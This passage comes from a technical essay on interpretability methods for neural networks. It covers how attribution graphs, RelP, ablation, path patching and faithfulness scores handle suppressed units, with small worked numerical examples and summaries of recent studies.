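gives the combined strength of all the paths between each pair of nodes, where I is the identity matrix. They keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the total influence on the logits, then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 of the edges.

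Because of the absolute values, a strongly suppressive feature can survive as easily as an excitatory one. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative edges to zero as an alternative, which would exclude any path containing a suppressive edge from a feature's measured influence. Even with absolute values, a feature's influence is not the same as its contribution.

In the small network at a = 3 and b = 1, the edges into y are +8 from h and −2 from g, so h gets 0.8 of the influence and g gets 0.2. Input b supplies 0.1 of the absolute input to h and 0.4 of that to g. Its two paths therefore have equal strength (0.1 × 0.8 = 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08), although the path through h contributes −1 to the output and the one through g contributes +4. The path through g scores too low because a and b largely cancel at g, leaving it with a small value. An 80% cut applied to the hidden units alone would keep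 h and remove g, and the remaining graph would account for an output of 8 instead of 6.

### The missing "can't answer" features

The graphs include only features that are active on the prompt, so silenced features are missing even before pruning.

Ameisen and colleagues encountered this problem while studying how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines whether it has enough information to answer a question. They found "can't answer" features that other features suppress when the question is about a familiar person or has a known answer. When the model gives a made-up answer about an unfamiliar person, the explanation has to include whatever kept the "can't answer" features off, which the default graph cannot show.

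The circuit is disinhibitory, like the path b → g → y. A known-entity feature suppresses a "can't answer" feature, which would otherwise suppress the answer. The path's contribution falls to zero once the "can't answer" feature is fully suppressed.

A question about an unknown person doesn't reveal the connection either. Ameisen and colleagues compared prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin. For Batkin, the "can't answer" features are active but the known-entity features are not, and an edge from an inactive source has a value of zero. The suppressive edge is therefore missing from both graphs. The same happens in the small network, where g is off at a = b = 1 and b is zero at a = 1, b = 0.

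The pair of prompts shows which inactive features to examine. Ameisen and colleagues looked at features that were active on at least one prompt in each pair. An analyst can then add the "can't answer" features to the Jordan graph and divide up their pre-activations there, as we did for g.

An earlier paper, *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), provides causal evidence that models have such a mechanism. It identifies directions in a model's activations that represent whether the model recognises an entity. Strengthening these directions could make a chat model invent answers about unknown entities or refuse to answer questions about known ones. The paper also reports that the unknown-entity directions suppress the attention of heads that retrieve facts about an entity. A graph with fixed attention patterns would miss this suppression of attention even if it included every inactive feature.

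### Searching without a good pair

Paired prompts work well when the researcher already suspects what the model is responding to, because choosing a pair requires a hypothesis. They are less useful for finding mechanisms nobody thought to look for, which is a large part of the appeal of attribution graphs.

Comparing a pair of prompts can also turn up inactive features that nothing suppresses. Hanna and Ameisen studied prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an" because the word after the article is "accountant". In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" were active before the article and helped select "an". When models with 4 and 8 billion parameters wrongly chose "a", far fewer such planning features were active than when they chose correctly. Strengthening the planning features on the failed prompts made "an" much more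 likely, so their weakness contributed to the errors. The comparison doesn't show whether other features suppressed the missing ones or whether the missing ones received too little excitation. Separating the missing features' pre-activations into contributions from each input would distinguish these cases.

Ameisen and colleagues suggest removing active features one at a time and recording which inactive features turn on. They describe these inactive features as "one ablation away" from being active. This search would need no pair. It would find g in the small network but miss the earlier unit k, because either of two suppressors can keep k off alone. Such misses could be common in a language model, where many similar features often respond to the same thing. Ameisen and colleagues frequently have to group similar features before an intervention has a clear effect. If ten features all indicate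 that Michael Jordan is famous, removing any one of them may leave "can't answer" off.

Suppression is hard to read directly from the weights between features, without looking at individual prompts, because millions of features share one residual stream. Almost every pair of features therefore has some weight between them, including pairs that never interact in practice. Ameisen and colleagues call the weights between such pairs interference weights. In a sample covering about 150 million tokens, even many of the largest positive weights connected features that were never active together.

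They therefore scale each weight by how much the two features are active at the same time:

scaled weight = V × E[aₛaₜ] / E[aₜ],

where V is the original weight, aₛ and aₜ are the activations of the source and target, and E is the average over many texts. The filter makes the strongest connections much easier to interpret, but it removes the most effective suppressors. If a source always turns its target off, they are never active together, and the scaled weight is zero.

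Suppose the small network's data consist of a = 1, b = 0 and a = 1, b = 1 in equal numbers. Input b turns g off completely, so the two are never active together, and the filter discards this suppression by changing the weight between them from −2 to 0. Input b only weakens h, which stays on, so the filter keeps this suppression but changes the weight from −1 to −0.4.

Without the filter, a large negative weight is hard to interpret. Two features may never occur together because they belong to unrelated topics, or because one prevents the other from activating. Distinguishing these cases requires an input that excites the target, as with the search for least activating images.

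*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) solves part of the problem. It builds each graph backwards from one chosen feature and explains that feature's pre-activation instead of its output. This works even when the feature is inactive, so a suppressed feature can have a full graph of what excited and suppressed it. Someone still has to choose the feature, and the graph includes only active features as sources, so it can't trace a cause through a second inactive feature.

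### A dog feature that suppresses cats

Mazur and colleagues developed their method for image generators, which also use transformers. They studied FLUX.1[schnell], which turns random noise into a picture in four steps and processes the prompt and the image in separate streams. They trained transcoders for the MLP layers in both streams.

The graph of an image feature for cats contains a text feature that responds most strongly to the word "dog" and has many negative edges. The hypothesis was that this text feature keeps cat features off when the prompt asks for a dog. The test multiplied the activations of selected features by negative numbers in 12 scenes, with three random starting points each. Annotators judged the images without knowing which intervention had produced them.

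| Prompt | Features changed, and multiplier | Result in 36 images |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | Cat features, −60 | Cat disappeared in 32 |
| Dog | Suppressor, −60 | No cat appeared |
| Dog | Dog features, −60 | Dog disappeared in 29, cat appeared in 1 |
| Dog | Dog features, −20, and suppressor, −30 | Dog became a cat in 13 |

Changing the suppressor alone never produced a cat, which fits the graph, since other features still specified a dog. Changing the suppressor and those features together produced a cat in about a third of cases. An experiment that changed only one group of features at a time would therefore have found almost no sign that the suppressor mattered.

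The evidence has two weaknesses. Mazur and colleagues acknowledge that the combined test used different strengths from the single tests, so there is no direct comparison with dog features at −20 alone. Also, multiplying a suppressor's activation by −30 reverses and amplifies its effect, turning a contribution of −1 to a cat feature into +30. The experiment shows that this strong reversal can help produce a cat, but setting the suppressor to zero would better test whether it was suppressing the cat features.

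In another of their cases, suppression fails. When asked for a white stop sign, the model usually draws a red one. In the graph of a feature for red, features on the words "stop sign" contribute positively and features for the requested white contribute negatively, but the positive contributions outweigh the negative ones. Because the red feature stays active, its graph shows both sets of contributions without any special search.

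Mazur and colleagues tried to correct the colour for three such objects, generating 30 images of each. Suppressing the red feature alone produced the requested colour in a minority of images, while also suppressing three of its sources from the graph did so in 26 to 30 of the 30. Part of this gain could come from changing more features, so in a larger test on eight prompts they compared the three features from the graph with three that tend to be active together with the red feature. Using the features from the graph gave the right colour in 82.1% of images, compared with 76.7% for the others, but the difference was not significant. It also destroyed the object less often, in 13.8% of images compared with 21.7%.

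These graphs have large gaps too. For features in the image stream, known features accounted for only 46% of the pre-activation (apart from a constant), and error terms for 30%.

### Neurons instead of features

Error terms arise because transcoders are imperfect copies, so another option is to use the model's own neurons. Researchers had mostly avoided this because they expected neuron-based explanations to be too large and too hard to interpret. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that these explanations can be as small as those using learned features if researchers measure the right activations and score them well.

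Their scoring method is RelP, which Jafari and colleagues published in 2025 and which adapts layer-wise relevance propagation to transformers. RelP leaves the model's output unchanged but simplifies the backward pass by treating part of each nonlinear operation as a constant:

| Operation | What it computes | What RelP holds constant |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | x divided by the typical size of the vector's entries | The divisor |
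| SiLU activation | x · σ(x) | σ(x) |
| Attention | A weighted sum of vectors from other tokens | The weights |

SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU that multiplies its input x by σ(x), a number between 0 and 1. σ(x) is about 0.27 at x = −1 and about 0.007 at x = −5. A moderately suppressed neuron therefore still passes some credit back to its inputs, but a strongly suppressed one passes almost none.

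RelP needs one more rule for places where the model multiplies two signals, as it does inside each MLP layer. If p = u · v, then multiplying each signal by its gradient gives u and v a score of p each, for a total of 2p. The half rule divides both scores by two, so the total stays at p instead of doubling at every multiplication.

The score of a neuron is

(value on the actual prompt − value on a comparison prompt) × gradient of the output in the simplified model.

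With a suitable comparison prompt, this formula gives credit to silenced neurons. In the small network, when the input is a = b = 1 and the comparison is a = 1, b = 0, g scores +2 and h scores −1, the same as their conductances. Tracing g's score back to b would still require passing through a closed gate. Arora and colleagues use a comparison value of zero when they have no paired prompts, and g would then score zero.

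Arora and colleagues tested the method on the open language model Llama 3.1 8B with a standard set of sentences that test subject-verb agreement. For example, "The secretaries near the cars" should continue with "have", not "has". Each sentence had a partner whose subject differed in number, and the output to explain was the logit of the correct verb minus that of the incorrect one. They kept the highest-scoring neurons and set all the others to their average values. If the chosen neurons are a good set, the logit difference persists when only they are kept and disappears when they are removed.

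Much of the improvement came from measuring the neurons' own activations, which reduced the number of units needed by a factor of about 100. Earlier comparisons had used the MLP layer's output, which mixes the neurons together. With integrated gradients as the scoring method, neurons were still somewhat less efficient than the features of sparse autoencoders, which are similar to transcoders but reconstruct a layer's activations instead of predicting its output from its input. RelP closed this gap. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests, though the paper's summary gives a figure of around 100. RelP also needed only one backward pass per sentence, compared with ten for integrated gradients.

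RelP slightly improved the results for autoencoders trained on MLP outputs but not for those trained on the residual stream, so part of the gap had come from the scoring method rather than the neurons themselves. Subject-verb agreement is a narrow task, however, and the sentences follow four simple templates. Arora and colleagues also applied their method to a question that requires identifying the state a city is in and then naming that state's capital. Small groups of neurons carried out specific steps, such as identifying the state, and changing their activations could change the answer.

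Using neurons removes the error terms, but a neuron may still respond to several unrelated things, so it can be harder to identify what caused the suppression even though the neuron's negative contribution is real.

### How models process "not"

Negation seems like an obvious place to look for suppression. To complete "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", a model could activate many animals and then suppress the amphibians. Or it could combine "not" and "amphibian" into a new representation that directly promotes other animals, such as mammals. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou et al., 2026) calls these suppression and construction.

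Raising the logit for "mammal" has the same effect on the logit difference as lowering the logit for "frog", so an analyst has to examine the two logits separately to tell which occurred.

Zhou and colleagues found both mechanisms in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and construction played the larger role. Attention first brings information about "not" to the position of the negated word. Attention layers in the middle of the model then carry a combined representation to the end of the prompt. In more than 80% of examples, the researchers found evidence that these layers promoted concepts related to the negated phrase, such as "solid" for "not gas". The same layers suppressed the original concept, but less strongly.

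These models process negation partly through negative contributions, but mostly through positive contributions to the right answer, even though the negating word in the input serves to exclude something. A search limited to negative edges would therefore miss the main mechanism.

Models also often fail at negation. For example, they may complete "An animal that cannot fly is a" with "bird". Zhou and colleagues tested six open models on 648 pairs of prompts with and without a negation. The models preferred the right answer in 92% to 97% of cases without a negation but only 45% to 58% with one. Yet adding the negation shifted the logit difference in the right direction in at least 95% of pairs, so the models were responding to it, but often too weakly to prefer the right answer.

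The main cause was excess excitation in later layers. Some attention heads there promote words associated with the negated concept, whether or not the prompt contains "not". Zhou and colleagues disabled attention from a chosen layer onwards by letting each token attend only to itself and the first token, which carries no useful information. Accuracy on the negated prompts rose to between 64% and 69%. These figures are probably somewhat optimistic because they are for the best starting layer in each model.

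### Explaining where attention goes

Both negation and entity recognition depend on what attention heads attend to, which the original attribution graphs don't explain. In the sentence "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". Ameisen and colleagues' graph traces this prediction to the earlier word "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to that word and not another.

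Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extend the graphs to answer this question. Before an attention head decides how much to draw from a token, it computes a score from the vectors of two tokens: the one doing the attending and the one it might attend to. If we write each vector as a sum of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

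score = Σᵢⱼ sᵢ tⱼ Mᵢⱼ + terms for biases and errors.

Here sᵢ is the activation of feature i at the attending token, tⱼ is the activation of feature j at the other token, and Mᵢⱼ is a weight for that pair. A positive term increases attention to the other token, and a negative term reduces it. Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge, so that an analyst knows which heads to examine.

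For the second "Aunt", the relevant heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues removed the contribution of the aunt-or-uncle name features on "Sally" from these heads' attention scores, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted other common names for aunts. In a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the heads attended to features marking an answer as correct.

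To provide this extra detail while keeping the number of paths through attention manageable, Kamath and colleagues replaced transcoders with sparse autoencoders at every layer. The edges through MLP layers are then no longer linear, so they may describe the model's behavior only very close to the prompt being studied.

Attention can also suppress a token without any negative weight. A head's attention weights across the available tokens must add up to 1, so a higher score for one token leaves less attention for the others. If two tokens have scores of 2 and 0, the first gets 88% of the attention. If the second token's score then rises to 4, the first gets only 12%, even though its own score hasn't changed. Explaining why a head ignored a token may therefore require explaining the scores of all the others.

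Kamath and colleagues can calculate the terms for every token, including the negative ones, but they had to search for the important inhibitory effects by hand. Lindsey (2026) announced in December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved its main focus from fully explaining how models work to research likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

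## Testing whether the explanation is right

An attribution can be wrong because its scores were miscalculated, or because correctly calculated scores measure something other than what the reader has in mind. No single check catches both kinds of error, and several common checks miss silenced units.

### Do the scores add up?

The quickest check compares the sum of the scores with the change in output. The difference is the completeness error. A large error suggests a fault in the calculation, such as too few integration steps, missing biases or a rule that does not conserve relevance.

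Liu and colleagues found that, for a vision transformer given photographs of pill bottles, the error fell from 1.8% of the output change with 128 integration steps to 0.2% with 512. For their digit classifier, the error was below 1% after only 8 steps.

A small total error doesn't guarantee that every score is right, because coarse integration can miss a neuron that the input turns off. With 8 integration steps, every path from the neuron studied scored exactly zero on 179 of the 1,012 images of a 3. With 16 steps, this happened on 38 images. The likely reason is that the neuron is on at the black baseline and the digit turns it off before the first step.

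Nor can this check settle the choice of baseline, as the four conflicting attributions of y at a = b = 1 showed.

### Replacing a unit's value

Ablation tests an explanation by replacing a unit's activation with a reference value. The unit's effect is the original output minus the new output. The reference is usually zero, the unit's mean over a dataset, or its value on a counterfactual input.

Suppose the small network's data consist of a = 1, b = 0 and a = 1, b = 1 in equal numbers. At a = b = 1, with a = 1, b = 0 as the counterfactual, ablating one hidden unit at a time gives these effects:

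| Reference | New value of h | Effect of h | New value of g | Effect of g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 2.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | +1 |
| Counterfactual | 3 | −1 | 1 | +2 |

Zero ablation can't show the effect of silencing g, because g is already zero. It also gives h a positive effect, whereas the counterfactual gives a negative one because b lowers h from 3 to 2. The counterfactual effects of both units equal their conductances from the baseline (1, 0). A disagreement between an attribution and an ablation is therefore evidence of an error only if both use the same reference.

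Each reference can also put the network in a state it never normally reaches. Arora and colleagues give this as a drawback of zeros, but it applies to mean and counterfactual values too. No input in the small dataset gives g its mean value of 0.5, and no input gives h = 2 and g = 1 together, the state that the counterfactual ablation of g creates.

Researchers often call the counterfactual version activation patching. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two directions. Putting a counterfactual value into the original run tests whether a component is necessary, and putting the original value into the counterfactual run tests whether it is sufficient. For g, both directions give +2 because the output is linear in g. The directions disagree when either of two suppressors can keep a unit off by itself, as in the OR gates that Chen and colleagues found.

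### Patching one path

Ablating a unit affects every path through it. Path patching instead sends the counterfactual input down one weight path while all the others keep the actual input. To patch b → g → y, we recompute g with b = 0, which gives g = 1, while h still receives b = 1. The output falls from 2 to 0, so the path's effect is +2.

The result can depend on which other paths we patch at the same time. We can remove one path from the full network, or start with every path patched and restore only that one. Averaging over all combinations of the other paths gives the path's Shapley value. With (0, 0) as both the counterfactual and the baseline, the small network at a = b = 1 gives:

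| Weight path | Path contribution | Remove one | Restore one | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a → h → y | +3 | +2 | +3 | +2.5 |
| b → h → y | −1 | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| a → g → y | 0 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| b → g → y | 0 | +2 | 0 | +1 |
| Sum | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Only the path contributions and the Shapley values add up to the change in output. But the path contributions miss g. Removing the path b → g → y shows that b keeps g off. The Shapley values match RevealCancel's path scores.

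In a linear network, all four columns would be the same. Liu and colleagues show that nonlinearity makes them differ even without gates. In their toy network, d = a + b − ab, the output at a = b = 1 is 1. The effects of removing one path at a time add up to 0, because removing either of the two paths through the product removes the whole product, which is therefore counted twice. The effects of restoring one path at a time add up to 2, because neither path through the product has any effect alone. Path contribution splits the product equally between those two paths and agrees with the Shapley values. The two measures agree whenever the output is linear in each path's copy of its input while the other copies stay fixed. A ReLU gate breaks that condition, and in the small network the two measures differ on every path.

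Path contributions and patching effects may still be close in practice. For the 100 strongest paths from their digit-classifier neuron, Liu and colleagues measured the patching effect in 3,001 combinations, with random sets of the other first-layer neurons at their baseline values. The contributions closely followed the patching effects, and the differences between the two were much smaller than much of the variation between combinations. However, they chose the 100 paths by contribution, so the test could not have included a path like b → g → y, which has a large patching effect but a contribution of zero.

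### Which way the sign points

If removing a source lowers a target, the source was raising it. The sign is easy to get backwards because many programs record the effect of an ablation as the new value minus the old one, which gives an excitatory source a negative number.

*Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Kendiukhov, 2026) examines two models trained on gene activity in individual cells. In one, Geneformer, Kendiukhov set 120 sparse autoencoder features to zero, one at a time, and measured the changes in later features across 200 cells. This produced 52,116 large and consistent effects, 80.1% of which the paper labels "inhibitory".

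The study defines each effect as the target's activation after ablation minus its activation before. In the 80.1% of cases labeled "inhibitory", the target's activation fell when the source was removed, so the source is excitatory. Only the remaining 19.9%, labeled "excitatory", are suppressive. Kendiukhov's interpretation fits this reading because it describes the first group of targets as depending on their sources and the second as released from suppression. The reported "inhibitory dominance" is therefore the opposite of what the experiment found. In the second model, scGPT, the suppressive share is 34.5%.

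Even these shares may overstate direct suppression, because an ablation measures the source's total effect through all the features in between. The autoencoders also keep only the 32 strongest features at each position, so when one feature drops out, another can take its place even if no negative weight connects the source to the new feature.

### When the network compensates

An ablation can have no effect on the output even though the component was contributing a lot. Consider a network with a main unit and a backup:

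main = ReLU(x)

backup = ReLU(x − 2 × main)

y = main + backup

At x = 1, the main unit is 1 and the backup's pre-activation is −1, so the backup is off and y = 1. If we set the main unit to zero, the backup rises to 1 and y stays at 1, so the main unit's total effect is 0. To measure its direct effect, we set it to zero while holding the backup at zero. Then y falls to 0, so the direct effect is +1, which matches the path sum.

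The main unit suppresses the backup unit, so ablating the main unit can turn on the backup, which then compensates for the loss. A large attribution with a small ablation effect may therefore indicate suppression rather than a wrong attribution. To distinguish the two, one can check which units turn on after the ablation, then repeat the ablation with those units held off.

Liu and colleagues cite a 2023 study by McGrath and colleagues as evidence that this happens in language models, where removing one attention head often leads others to make up for it. Liu and colleagues also mention heads in GPT-2 small that suppress the word the model is about to predict. These heads could make up for part of the loss without any backup, because they have less to suppress when another head stops supporting the word.

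### Faithfulness and circuit completeness

Many explanations of language models select a circuit, a set of components and connections that is supposed to carry out a task. Arora and colleagues tested theirs by keeping only the selected neurons and then by removing them, and each test has a standard score. Let m be the average of the output to explain, usually a logit difference, over a set of examples. Then

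faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

circuit completeness = [m(C̄) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)],

where M is the full model, ∅ is the model with every component ablated, C is the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, and C̄ is the model with only the circuit ablated. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a circuit completeness of 0. Despite its name, the second score has no connection with whether attributions add up.

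Both scores depend on the kind of ablation. At a = b = 1, we can treat each set of hidden units in the small network as a circuit. The counterfactual is again a = 1, b = 0.

| Circuit | Faithfulness, zero ablation | Circuit completeness, zero ablation | Faithfulness, counterfactual ablation | Circuit completeness, counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h | 1 | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| g | 0 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
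| h and g | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

h alone is a perfect circuit under zero ablation but worse than no circuit under counterfactual ablation, because g becomes active again and lowers the output. A faithfulness score above 1, such as the score of 2 for g, means that the circuit outperforms the full model, so it has probably left out something that lowers the output. Averaging over many examples can hide this, because scores that are too high on some examples cancel scores that are too low on others.

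Studies also differ in which connections they leave intact. Most keep every outgoing connection of each selected component, including those the search rejected. When Makou and colleagues kept only the selected connections, accuracy was up to 85 percentage points lower. A high score in a test that keeps the rejected connections is therefore weak evidence for a particular set of paths.

### How much circuits vary with the inputs

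Makou and colleagues tested whether differences between circuits indicate different mechanisms. They used a copying task in which a sequence such as A B C D appears and A B C is later repeated, so the model should continue with D. They made four sets of tokens, grouped by how often the tokens occur in the training data, and a control set that mixed tokens at their natural frequencies. They ran the search three times for each set in five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which produced 75 circuits.

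The circuits differed between frequency bands, and those for rare tokens were larger. But connections found for only one band also improved performance on the others. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Even repeated searches within the same band gave different circuits.

Redundancy is a plausible explanation. The search removes connections whose loss has little effect, so when either of two routes is enough on its own, it can discard either one. A small difference in the data may determine which one it removes.

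This negative result could mean that the tests were too weak. Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue. In six of these models, ablations had confirmed that the rules used different components, and the same tests detected the difference. In the Pythia models, the tests could reliably detect an advantage of about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points on a circuit's own band, depending on the model, so they could have missed smaller differences.

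Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, demonstrate the opposite mistake, in which a single circuit has high faithfulness but combines more than one mechanism. In Llama 3.1 8B, a circuit found on addition problems had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition but −0.17 on entity binding, a task that asks which object is in which box. A circuit found on entity binding scored only 0.12 on addition. But a circuit found on an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. Only 2% of its connections were in neither of the separate circuits.

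The same can happen within one task. Rai and colleagues made variants of four tasks by changing features such as the sentence structure or the number of people mentioned. They tested whether a circuit found on one variant worked on another. Across three models, they compared 136 pairs of variants. Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 pairs, in only one direction for 86 and in neither for 7. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for questions about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

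These findings are compatible with those from the copying task. Changing how common the tokens are doesn't change the problem, but asking about the eighth object instead of the first may require a different calculation. In both studies, testing a circuit on the other inputs was more informative than comparing lists of connections. Among the pairs that Rai and colleagues tested, the median overlap was only slightly higher for circuits that transferred both ways (0.54) than for those that transferred neither way (0.45).

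Suppression is especially hard to find when the mechanism varies across examples. The usual search averages each connection's score over all the examples, so a connection that raises the output on half of them and lowers it on the other half can average zero and be left out of the circuit. Rai and colleagues suggest first grouping examples with similar scores, then searching for a circuit in each group.

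### Predicting the effect of a perturbation

An attribution graph also implies what should happen if a feature changes. Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and recorded the changes in later features. The graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the size of the resulting change. This is good evidence that the graphs identify which features matter. But the influence estimates have no sign, and the changes were measured as absolute values, so the correlation doesn't show whether the graphs distinguish suppression from excitation.

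The experiments are also almost certain to agree with the graph on direct connections. Both hold the model's attention patterns fixed, so a direct edge represents an almost fixed linear effect. Suppose that feature A excites B, B excites C, and C raises a word's logit. Inhibiting A will lower B almost by construction, so the real test is whether C and the logit then fall too.

Effects in later layers are harder to predict. Ameisen and colleagues made the same small changes in the original model and in the simplified model behind the graph. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The discrepancies grew over further layers, and the predicted sizes became less reliable than the predicted directions. They describe the predictions as reasonably good a few layers downstream and much worse many layers downstream. An explanation in which one feature suppresses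 a second, which would otherwise have suppressed a third, therefore needs a test of the effect on the third feature as well as on the second.

The case studies check whether effects have the predicted sign, and most interventions worked as expected. However, the interventions often had to reverse a feature's activation instead of setting it to zero, and the case studies usually report the range of layers where the intervention worked best. Such results can confirm that one feature suppresses another, but they don't reliably show how strongly.

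### Randomising the weights

An explanation of what a network has learned should change if we destroy what it has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposed replacing the weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputing the explanation each time. If the explanation hardly changes, it can't depend much on the weights that were replaced.

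When *Playing the Network Backward* applied this test to distributions over paths, it measured the difference between two networks by the Hellinger distance,

H = √(1 − Σ √(pq)),

where p and q are the probabilities that the two networks assign to the same path, and the sum runs over all paths. H is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no path in common. Suppose one network sends all the relevance from y to a through h, and another sends it all through g. Their heatmaps are identical because a gets everything, but H is 1.

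The distance rose as soon as the first layer was randomised and stayed near the value for two completely random networks. But under the standard alpha-beta rule on ViT-B/16, the heatmaps from the trained and fully randomised networks still had an absolute rank correlation of 0.45, the highest of any method tested.

The sensitivity of the path distributions doesn't make the heatmap more trustworthy, and the heatmap is what most people look at. A large distance also doesn't show that the path scores are right, since a method that used the weights in some arbitrary way would also react to random ones. Binder and colleagues similarly showed in 2023 that uninformative, noisy heatmaps can easily do well in randomisation tests. The test can therefore give good reason to distrust an explanation, but it can't show that the explanation is right.

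### Inputs that cancel noise

An explanation can describe the network correctly and still mislead someone who wants to learn about the data. Suppose we want to recover a signal z, but can measure only

x₁ = z + n and x₂ = n,

where n is noise unrelated to z. The best network is y = x₁ − x₂, which equals z exactly. The second input is a suppressor variable in the statistical sense, meaning an input with no relationship to the target that nevertheless improves the prediction, here by removing noise from another input.

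If z = 1 and n = 2, x₁ contributes +3 and x₂ contributes −2. If z = 1 and n = −2, the contributions are −1 and +2. In both cases the contributions sum to the output, and setting either input to zero confirms them. But x₂ is not evidence for or against any value of z, and the sign of its contribution depends only on the noise n.

Wilming, Haufe and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analyse a similar problem with two classes. Only the first input differs between the classes, but the noise in the two inputs is correlated. If c is the correlation and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the noise, the best linear classifier has

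w₂ / w₁ = −c s₁ / s₂.

The second weight is therefore non-zero whenever the noise is correlated. Most of the popular explanation methods they analysed give this input some importance, which they regard as a failure because the input has no statistical association with the class.

Whether a nonzero score for x₂ is a failure depends on what the score is meant to explain. The network does use x₂, and its output would be z + n without it, so a path-based explanation that gave x₂ a score of zero would misdescribe the calculation. The error is to read the score as a fact about the world, for example by concluding that a patient's high value of x₂ indicates the absence of a disease. To correct for this in linear models, Haufe and colleagues proposed in 2014 multiplying the weights by the covariance of the inputs. The result measures how each input varies with the model's output, and it is zero for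 x₂.

The single-cell study shows the same gap. Kendiukhov compared gene-level predictions from the traced connections with experiments that reduced the activity of individual genes in real cells. The predicted direction was right 56.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Kendiukhov concludes that the models mainly encode which genes are active together, rather than which genes control others. The connections could therefore describe the model accurately and still be nearly useless for predicting the result of an experiment.

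### The impossibility theorem

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove a limit on what attribution scores can reveal about a network when the method satisfies completeness and linearity, as integrated gradients and Shapley values do. Suppose someone sees only these scores and has to decide between two claims about how the model behaves near an input, such as whether raising a feature slightly would raise or lower the output. For a sufficiently varied class of models, no way of using the scores is guaranteed to do better than random guessing.

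Two functions of a single input illustrate the main idea:

F(x) = ReLU(x)

E(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − ¾)

E and F are both 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. With a baseline of 0, every method that satisfies completeness therefore gives x a score of +1 for both functions. But near x = 1, increasing x raises F by 1 per unit and lowers E by 2 per unit. By linearity, the same argument applies to functions that are sums of separate functions, one for each input.

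The proof needs a class of models whose behaviour near the input can change without changing the scores, and ReLU networks easily meet this requirement. It also assumes that the baseline lies outside the immediate neighbourhood of the input. If the baseline were so close that the function was linear between the two points, the scores would reveal the local slope.

This is a worst case, and trained networks may not contain such awkward functions, but the example needn't be contrived. In the small network, integrated gradients from (1, 0) gives b a score of +1 at a = b = 1, although raising b slightly would lower the output.

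A better defence is that +1 correctly describes the change from b = 0 to b = 1 and was never meant to be a slope. The theorem is a reason not to use a score for one question to answer another. It doesn't cover other tools such as the plain gradient, which doesn't satisfy completeness.

Path-based explanation can also use more than the score of each input. For E at x = 1, both gates are open, and the products of the weights along the two paths are 2 and −4, which add up to the correct slope of −2. Finding this slope requires the weights and gates, because the integrated path scores of +2 and −1 are not enough to tell whether the output is rising or falling.

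Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then, where possible, answering it by running the model on changed inputs.
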